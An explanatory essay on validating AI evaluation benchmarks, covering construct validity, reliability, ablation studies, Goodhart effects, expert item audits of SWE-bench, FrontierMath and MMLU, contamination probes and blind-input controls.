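# Validating an evaluation benchmark before trusting experiments that optimise against it

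## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves, to compare systems, and to decide which changes are worth keeping. Validating a benchmark means gathering evidence that its score tracks what its users want to learn about. Psychologists worked on the same problem for tests of people decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary of validation comes from them.

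*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had funded ambitious AI projects and found it hard to tell whether they had made progress. It turned to narrower problems with public training data and scored the resulting programs on data their builders had not seen. Beating the best previous score later became the usual way to justify a new method in machine learning. A fault in a benchmark can therefore affect which methods researchers build, as well as what they believe about those methods.

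### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks by separating each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon, or target capability, is the ability or behaviour of interest. The task is a proxy for the phenomenon, the metric turns the answers into a number, and the claim is what someone concludes from that number.

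Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. A made-up problem of the same type is "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys three boxes and gives half the pencils away. How many does she have left?" The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer such questions in a few words. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it is identical to the one in the key (18 for the pencil problem). The claim might be that a model scoring 90% reasons well.

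Something can go wrong at each step. The GSM8K paper describes the difficulty of its problems as a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score could come from either. The problems also require arithmetic, which is why the paper's own model uses a calculator. A strict exact-match program could reject "18 pencils" when the expected answer is "18". The claim based on the score can also be too broad. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning in general.

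A benchmark score can support some claims and not others. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the inference I follows from the measurement M only together with further assumptions A. Stronger inferences need more assumptions.

| Claim based on a GSM8K score of 90% | What must hold besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model would get about 90% on new questions of the same kind | The test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them |
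| It would do about as well on other grade-school maths tests | Performance carries over to related question sets, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | The task captures the essentials of reasoning, the questions represent its main kinds, and the metric reflects success at it |
| A school should use it as a tutor | The decision rule reflects usefulness, is fair across groups of pupils and has no harmful wider effects |

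Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, breaks the first assumption in the first row. A model that has memorised the pencil problem can answer 18 without working it out. Memorising part of the answer, or closely related material, can have a similar effect. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that doesn't require a leak. When a whole field works to raise its score on one test, it keeps the methods that suit that test, and the benchmark ends up in effect contaminated.

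### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the target capability. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test publishers should establish before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A trait such as anxiety has no agreed measure to compare a test against, so the evidence has to come from a pattern of results that the theory of the trait predicts.

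They illustrate this with an imaginary test X. Scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Proneness to anxiety now seems a much better explanation of the scores than ambition.

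Four kinds of evidence from this tradition recur in work on AI benchmarks.

- Content validity concerns coverage: whether the questions sample the whole range of the capability. Bean and colleagues give the case of AIME, a mathematics exam that contestants sit without calculators. Its authors choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a good result says little about problems with large ones.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same capability. Models that do well on GSM8K should do well on other tests of school maths.
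- Discriminant validity is the absence of agreement with measures of something else. If GSM8K scores followed a test of obeying formatting instructions as closely as they followed other maths tests, the maths interpretation would be in trouble.
- Predictive validity is success in forecasting a later result that people care about, for instance how often a model gives real pupils correct help.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted validation to produce a statement of degree rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and they show how one might put bounds on that degree. Suppose a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that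 does call for some creativity, the same calculation gives 36% as a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

They also held that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick built a unified theory on this idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). In his theory, validity is a property of the meaning someone gives a score, and every kind of evidence bears on it. Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the instrument, which is valid if the trait really causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible, one describing what validity is and the other how to find out about it. Messick's account is more practical for deciding whether to trust an experiment, since it focuses on the specific conclusion being drawn.

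Messick divides the threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of the capability, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to it. Those reasons can lower scores, as when a history test is so hard to read that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as when the format or material contains clues that some test-takers already know. AI research usually calls such an influence a measurement artefact, meaning a feature of the test or its scoring that changes the score without any change in the target capability. A shortcut is a way to score well without the capability.

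### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements with different tasks, occasions or markers. A test can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If the answer key wrongly lists 16 for the pencil problem, the test will mark the correct answer as an error on every run.

In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific requests to AI agents, three language models judged 1,602 runs and ranked them in nearly the same order (a coefficient of agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect). However, they disagreed about how good the runs were. Two of the judges found that two of the nine competing models reached 8 on the scoring scale, and the third found that none did. The agreement about order does not show which judges are right about quality. It does not fully establish that the order is correct either, since three judges that shared a preference for,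 say, long answers would also agree with one another.

Making a test more internally consistent can even make it less valid, as Cronbach and Meehl warned. Forty near-copies of the pencil problem would give very consistent results but leave out most of mathematical reasoning.

### Ablation studies and optimising against a benchmark

An ablation study removes or replaces one component of a system to see how much the score depends on it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for new researchers, describes three designs. With a maths system that combines a new training set, a self-checking step and a calculator, a researcher can remove one component from the full system and measure the drop in score, add the components to the plain system one at a time, or swap a component for a simpler one, such as an off-the-shelf training set in place of the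 new one. These designs can give different results. If self-checking and the calculator catch the same errors, removing either one lowers the score only a little, while removing both lowers it a lot.

A clean ablation is evidence of how many points a component contributes on one benchmark, but not of whether it would help on any other. Krishnamachari adds that if the designers tuned every setting on the same workload that produces their headline numbers, those numbers measure the tuning. The usual safeguard is a held-out benchmark, one that played no part in choosing or tuning the system.

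A single ablation only measures how a change affects the score, whereas optimising against a benchmark also means acting on the result. A person or an AI agent proposes a change, runs the test, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats the process from the new version. The standard warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the common pattern as a mismatch between a proxy and its target that selection exposes. Selecting for high scores favours anything that raises them, including luck and flaws in the test.

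An observed gain therefore has three parts:

observed gain = true improvement + change in artefact + noise

True improvement is a change in the target capability. The artefact term covers everything else that moves the score systematically, including contamination and shortcuts. Noise is the variation between repeated tests of the same system. Averaging over more runs makes the score more reliable by reducing noise, but it doesn't make the score more valid, because the artefact remains. Adding the three terms is a simplification, since a change can interact with an artefact, but it is good enough to show how selection goes wrong.

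### An invented example

Suppose, ignoring noise, that a model solves 70 of 100 problems like those in GSM8K, but the grading program credits only 60 because it doesn't accept the format of ten correct answers (such as "eighteen" or "18 pencils"). The research team tries two changes. Change A improves the model's reasoning, so it solves two more problems and gets credit for both. Change B teaches the model the accepted answer format, so it gets credit for eight of the ten rejected answers.

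| Version | Problems solved | Answers credited | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 70 | 60 | |
| Change A | 72 | 62 | Drop |
| Change B | 70 | 68 | Keep |
| B plus change C | 73 | 67 | Drop |
| B plus change D | 70 | 70 | Keep |

B wins the first round by six points, and repeating the test would only make the team more confident. The second round starts from B. Change C has the model write out a check of its work. The model now solves 73 problems, the most so far, but the grading program rejects six of the correct answers because they are longer. The score falls to 67, so the team rejects C. Change D makes the model finish with a bare number, and the grading program now accepts the last two correct answers it had been rejecting. After two rounds, the score has risen by ten points, but the model solves the same number of problems as it did at the start.

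A final ablation would not uncover the mistake. Removing B from the finished system lowers the score by eight points and removing D lowers it by two, so the team would report B as the most important component, which is true as a statement about the benchmark. A more careful team might have tried A again on top of B and recovered its two points, but it would still have lost C and any later idea that depended on C.

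Whether B's eight points count as an artefact depends on the target capability. If another program must read the system's answers, correct formatting is part of that capability. Messick similarly argues that skill in communicating ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of what American teachers call mathematical power. The team in the example wanted better reasoning and mistook B's gain for it. Cronbach and Meehl cite an older version of this distinction. If coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, the test is working as intended, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

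Two published studies show similar effects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation suite. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.74. The correlation was only 0.25 on four others that scored free-form answers by exact match, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples that showed the models the expected format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that an average gain of about 27% from fine-tuning nearly vanished once every model had practised the task.

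### Is the right order enough?

Many researchers would reply that a benchmark need not be valid in all these senses, so long as it ranks systems correctly. Moritz Hardt defends this view in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He accepts the familiar criticisms of benchmarks but observes that the field still advanced by competing for leaderboard positions. His explanation is that model rankings largely carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly trust ImageNet, the photo-classification benchmark behind the advances of the 2010s, much more for rankings than for error rates.

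The argument seems at first to suit ablation studies well, because choosing between two versions only requires knowing which one is better. If a bad answer key lowers both versions' scores by five points, the difference between them is unaffected.

For that to work, the artefact's effects on the two versions must differ by less than the true difference between the versions. Noise must also be small relative to that true difference, and the versions must rank in the same order on the benchmark as on the target capability outside it. The invented example fails the first condition because A's two-point lead from ability is smaller than B's eight-point lead from format. Ablations are more vulnerable to this problem than comparisons between architectures, because one component often makes only a small true difference, which a slight artefact can reverse.

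Hardt notes that current language models train on vast web crawls, so one model may have had more training relevant to the test than another, which upsets the ranking. He would correct for this by giving every model the same task-specific training first. He also notes that when a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models can change the order at the top. A researcher has to check the conditions for each pair of versions, not just once for the whole benchmark. For example, the bad answer key may lower A's and B's scores by the same five points, while the strict grading program determines which scores higher.

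## Expert audits of questions, tests and answer keys

In an item audit, reviewers who know the subject check each item in a benchmark, meaning a question together with its answer key or tests, and decide whether correct work would pass and wrong work would fail. This is the most direct way to find faults like the strict grading program in the invented example. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts faulty items into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults.

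### How an audit works

Reviewers who first see the official answer, or someone else's complaint about it, may simply agree with it, so careful audits control the order in which reviewers see material. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a programming benchmark, engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution before seeing an AI system's analysis of it. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a stricter procedure on medical exam questions. Its auditor, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, chose its own answer before rating the key and did not see other models' answers. The researchers also mixed in 60 questions that every model had solved. A second reviewer then defended the key against each of the auditor's 136 complaints, and 125 of the complaints held up.

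Experts often disagree about why an answer was marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the fault lay with the benchmark, the grader or the model. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and gave different verdicts on 56 of them (29%), which a third review then settled. The other 54 questions got only one review because there weren't enough reviewers, so any disagreement about them would have been missed. The students could also see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

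Because expert time is expensive, many audits now use AI models to choose which items people should check. One approach needs only the answers that models have already given. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) analysed 114 models on seven benchmarks with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the 200 items the method ranked as most suspect, 95% were mislabelled. Another approach has an AI agent investigate the item itself.

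Such an agent can be wrong too. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of them in papers he knew. One supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by the evidence.

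### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

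The tests in SWE-bench come from the same project history as the original fix. Developers wrote them to check that particular fix, so the tests can reject a different one that works equally well. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks for this and similar problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on those 500 had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them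 extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code, so that its diagram-drawing tool reads type hints. The original fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution with an equivalent function under another name fails with an import error.

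Another 26 problems had tests that checked for things the task description leaves out. One of these problems, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a change that fixed three separate issues in one function. The description covers only one issue, a missing root in certain equations. Models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had various other faults.

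All 82 had passed review by three reviewers in 2024. A narrow test can look reasonable until someone writes a different correct solution that fails it. This may be why a strong model's repeated failures helped locate the faults.

The 138 audited problems are a poor guide to how common the faults are, because OpenAI chose them for o3's repeated failures, and a sample of failures will contain more than its share of impossible problems. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362, but there is no reason to expect 59% of those to be flawed in the same way. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. Those tests might instead be so lax that a wrong fix passes, and an audit of failed problems would miss that fault.

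*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how much auditing only the questions that models fail can distort an error estimate. It used VQA v2, a set of questions about images that ten people each answered. Some official answers have little support, such as "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. At most three people gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of the questions that every model failed. An auditor who generalised from those failures would overestimate the share of poorly supported answers about fourfold. Auditing failures helps find items to repair, but estimating the benchmark's error rate requires a random sample.

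### Solutions the models had already seen

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 passed 31 of the nearly impossible tasks. One, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", which it could have learned from the project's release notes. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these passes depended on memory.

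To look for memorised solutions more widely, the company used GPT-5 to question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and could vary its prompts over up to 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

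All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out a two-line Django fix after a hint that the login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess much of that fix from the hint, but it also included a password check that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, which is much harder to explain as a guess.

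The probes show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. Measuring the effect on scores requires other methods, such as replacing the questions with new ones.

Wrong answer keys can also help detect contamination, since ability would not lead a model to choose a wrong answer. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model had probably been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

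### SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, because a request that looks vague on its own may be clear to someone who knows the project's conventions. A researcher read the results of several independent passes and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, escalated disagreements and judged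 249 broken (34.1%). The company settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks selected by the initial filter, so any faults among the other 445 tasks would add to either count.

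Models can still pass some of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken. If all 249 were impossible, no model could pass more than 482 of the 731 tasks, or 65.9%. The best model passed 587, or 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249.

Part of the explanation is that the faults work in both directions. Overly strict tests and tests of requirements that the prompt omits or contradicts can reject correct work, while tests with low coverage can pass incomplete work. The engineers classed about 69 tasks mainly as having low-coverage tests, and even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. A model can pass an overly strict test if, for example, it happens to choose the required function name, infers it from the surrounding code or remembers it. The 80.3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of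 tasks the model really solved. It also doesn't measure whether a project could use the passing changes.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The problems range from undergraduate to research level. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample. These reviews found errors in about one problem in 20.

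The true figure was far higher, at 42% of the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of the original 350.

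The early estimate came from a random sample, so selection can't explain the gap. But a random sample only gives the rate of errors its reviewers can notice. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who reads through a solution can easily miss a mistake that solving the problem independently would expose.

The low estimate affected at least one conclusion about AI. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed that 10% of problems had errors, which it considered conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With 42% of problems faulty, errors alone could explain the entire 30% that seemed out of reach.

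According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% and 40%, according to OpenAI's own figures, as listed by Tech Jacks Solutions. Because these are different models, the gap reflects both the corrections and real progress. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so comparing its models with others requires extra care.

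### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and for years it was a standard measure of what language models know. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports an expert review of a sample of the questions, now called MMLU-Redux, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some errors were simple, such as an answer key that listed C when the question's source listed B.

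In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to find more wrong answer keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right for 61 of the 63.

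One of the questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with a key among the 12 models was strong evidence of an error, but it missed most of the errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those original keys. If the method catches the same 40% of wrong keys elsewhere, the 63 it found would be part of a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions.

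The method also depends on how many models agree and how independent they are. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models on MMStar, a test of image understanding, and found that when two were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. So even when all three models agree, they may share a mistake. Flags become less reliable still under a looser rule than unanimity. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models' answers matched each other but not the key, and only 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked had wrong keys.

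An AI verifier that reviews the flags could make the same mistakes as the models that raised them. For the cybersecurity questions, two people checked 50 sampled decisions by the AI verifier and confirmed 46. Checking a sample like this takes little effort and shows how far to trust the verifier.

### What broken items do to scores and differences

Suppose that a share *b* of a benchmark's items reject all correct work, and that a model can solve a share *p* of the sound ones. Its score is

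score = (1 − b) × p

With 30% of items broken, a perfect model scores 70%. Two models that can solve 80% and 75% of the working items score 56% and 52.5%, so a true difference of five points shrinks to 3.5. The smaller difference is harder to distinguish from noise, but the models' order is still right.

This simple case fits the FrontierMath result, and the results for the medical questions in *From Small to Large* were similar. Removing the 125 disputed questions raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

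Broken items don't always treat every model alike, however. Some pass certain models and fail others, so the formula needs a second term, with *q* for the model's pass rate on the broken items:

score = (1 − b) × p + b × q

The difference between two versions of a system then depends on *q* as well as *p*. Suppose 30% of items are broken and a team tries two changes. The first raises *p* by four points, which adds 2.8 points to the score. The second leaves *p* unchanged but adds training data containing some of the function names that narrow tests require. This raises *q* by ten points, which adds three points to the score. The team keeps the second change because it scores higher, even though its entire gain is an artefact from the *b* × *q* term in the earlier equation.

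Differences in *q* can be large in practice. Stanford University (2025) reports that in the *Fantastic Bugs* research, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on the original benchmark to second from the top after revision. A wrong key can even penalise ability directly, because a weak model sometimes guesses the keyed answer while a strong one avoids it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test in which models choose the better of two chatbot replies and the key records which one a person preferred. On items where AI reviewers had confirmed that the key was wrong, the models disagreed with it 73–83% of the time and lost credit for doing so.

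The first formula also gives a quick check on any reported score. The table shows the highest score possible if every known defect blocked correct work.

| Benchmark | Items | Known defective | Ceiling | A reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 249 | 65.9% | 80.3% |
| FrontierMath v1, Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 128 | 57.3% | 52% |
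| FrontierMath v1, Tier 4 | 50 | 19 | 62.0% | 40% |

Models that score above the ceiling, as on SWE-bench Pro, are passing defective items. When a score is just below the ceiling, there may be little left to measure. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified has about 95 problems left to solve, and at least 82 problems in the set are flawed. A team that tunes its system to gain those last few points could easily be selecting for luck or for memory of the original fixes.

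### Correct items that measure the wrong thing

With all 82 problems repaired, SWE-bench Verified would still consist of issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Content validity is a property of the whole set, so checking items one by one doesn't show whether they represent software engineering as a whole, or whether a gain on them would carry over to designing a new program in another language.

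A question with clear wording and a correct key can pass an item audit and still let a model reach the answer by a shortcut, without the target capability. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), PhD-level experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry examined 300 solutions by leading models to science questions, without knowing which ones an AI auditor had flagged. The experts and the auditor agreed that 67 of the solutions had used a shortcut. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are. Evaluators can check how much of a benchmark score could come from shortcuts by removing what the capability needs, for example by showing only the answer options, and running the test again.

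## Controls that remove the capability being tested

A negative control is a test run in which the model cannot use the target capability. The evaluator withholds something the task should require, such as the image in a question about an image, and scores the answers as usual. If the benchmark works as intended, the score falls to chance, and any score above chance must come from something other than the target capability. Unlike an item audit, a negative control needs no experts, and it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice from reading the questions one at a time.

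### Language inference without the premise

The best-known early cases come from natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a system should not be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

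Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses and labels of ten datasets, without the premises. On SNLI, the largest of them, the network got 69.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label and 89.3% for the best published system that read both sentences. The network clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

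Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% on SNLI with a much simpler program that looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words. They traced this result to habits among the crowd workers, who were given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, the workers often used "nobody" or "sleeping", since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment, they generalised, replacing "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". The example in their instructions also generalised, which may have taught them the habit.

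The fault is in how often words like "nobody" appear with each label across the whole dataset, which doesn't make any single item wrong. "Nobody is outside" contradicts a premise about people in a park, so an expert auditor would pass it.

Gururangan and colleagues checked how much full systems depended on these cues by splitting the test into questions the word-based program got right and questions it got wrong. The strongest of three systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and the researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But that system did not rely entirely on the same word cues, or it would have got every question in the second group wrong.

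### How to read a blind score

The score a model gets without the required input is usually called a blind score. Interpreting it requires knowing the score expected from guessing, which is one in *k* for questions with *k* options, the share of the most common label where labels are uneven, and roughly zero for most free-form answers.

A plain ratio of blind score to full score gives credit for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that gets 70% with the image and 50% without it "keeps" 71% of its score, although 50% is what a coin would get. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both:

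retention = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)

For one small vision model, the image benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse had nearly equal plain ratios of 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so only MathVerse had a serious problem.

It also helps to know how much of what the blind run left unsolved, the remaining headroom, the full system gets:

share of headroom = (full − blind) / (1 − blind)

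If the blind score equals chance, the share of headroom is the ordinary correction for guessing. For SNLI, retention is (69.0 − 34.3) / (89.3 − 34.3), or 63%, and the share of headroom is (89.3 − 69.0) / (100 − 69.0), or 65%. A system could earn most of the above-chance score without the premise, but the best system of the time also gained about two thirds of the points available above the blind score. Retention measures how exposed the benchmark is to such shortcuts, and the share of headroom measures how much evidence a particular score still provides.

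### Image benchmarks without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks with the images and videos removed. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores. They also tended to describe the missing picture as if they could see it, which the paper calls a mirage. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% in 14 models.

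The 70–80% figure is a plain ratio that includes points earned by guessing. Asadi and colleagues also report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the blind score was larger than the gain from adding the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 points blind and gained 28.1 from the images. But MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so guessing alone is expected to score 25 points. Subtracting those leaves a blind score of 22.9, which is smaller than the gain from the images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options, the blind score is still larger than the gain after the same correction (23.8 points against 17.7).

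The next table compares SNLI and these two results with a newer benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 522 open-ended questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars.

| Benchmark and system | Full | Blind | Chance | Retention | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, best system of 2018 | 89.3% | 69.0% | 34.3% | 63% | 65% |
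| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 45% | 54% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% | about 0% | 12% | 50% |

The SNLI row compares two different systems, while each of the other rows compares one model with itself. MicroVQA comes out worst as a test of reading microscope images, because GPT-5.1 gained only a third of the headroom from the images.

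In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the blind passes look mostly like luck. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the questions at least once in three blind attempts but only four all three times, and the passes were concentrated among questions with two possible answers. The wording of a few questions did reveal the answer. One asks what process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and the model correctly answered that it was a flash flood.

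The wording of the blind prompt can change the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they simply left the image out. An evaluator who asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark can be answered without the images. The blind prompt in Humanity's Sixth Sense told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so the blind score of 6.6% is probably too low. Even if a model willing to guess scored three times as high, nearly two thirds of the 53.6 points would still depend on the media.

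### Patterns that a blind test misses

A blind test of a ready-made model shows what that model can already answer, but a team that optimises against a benchmark also needs to know what its system could learn to answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this directly in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored every part. The model never trains on a question it is about to answer, so any improvement comes from patterns shared across the test.

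On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, a similar test for images, it added 13.1 points. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, which creates patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is books, the answer is books in 60 of 64 cases.

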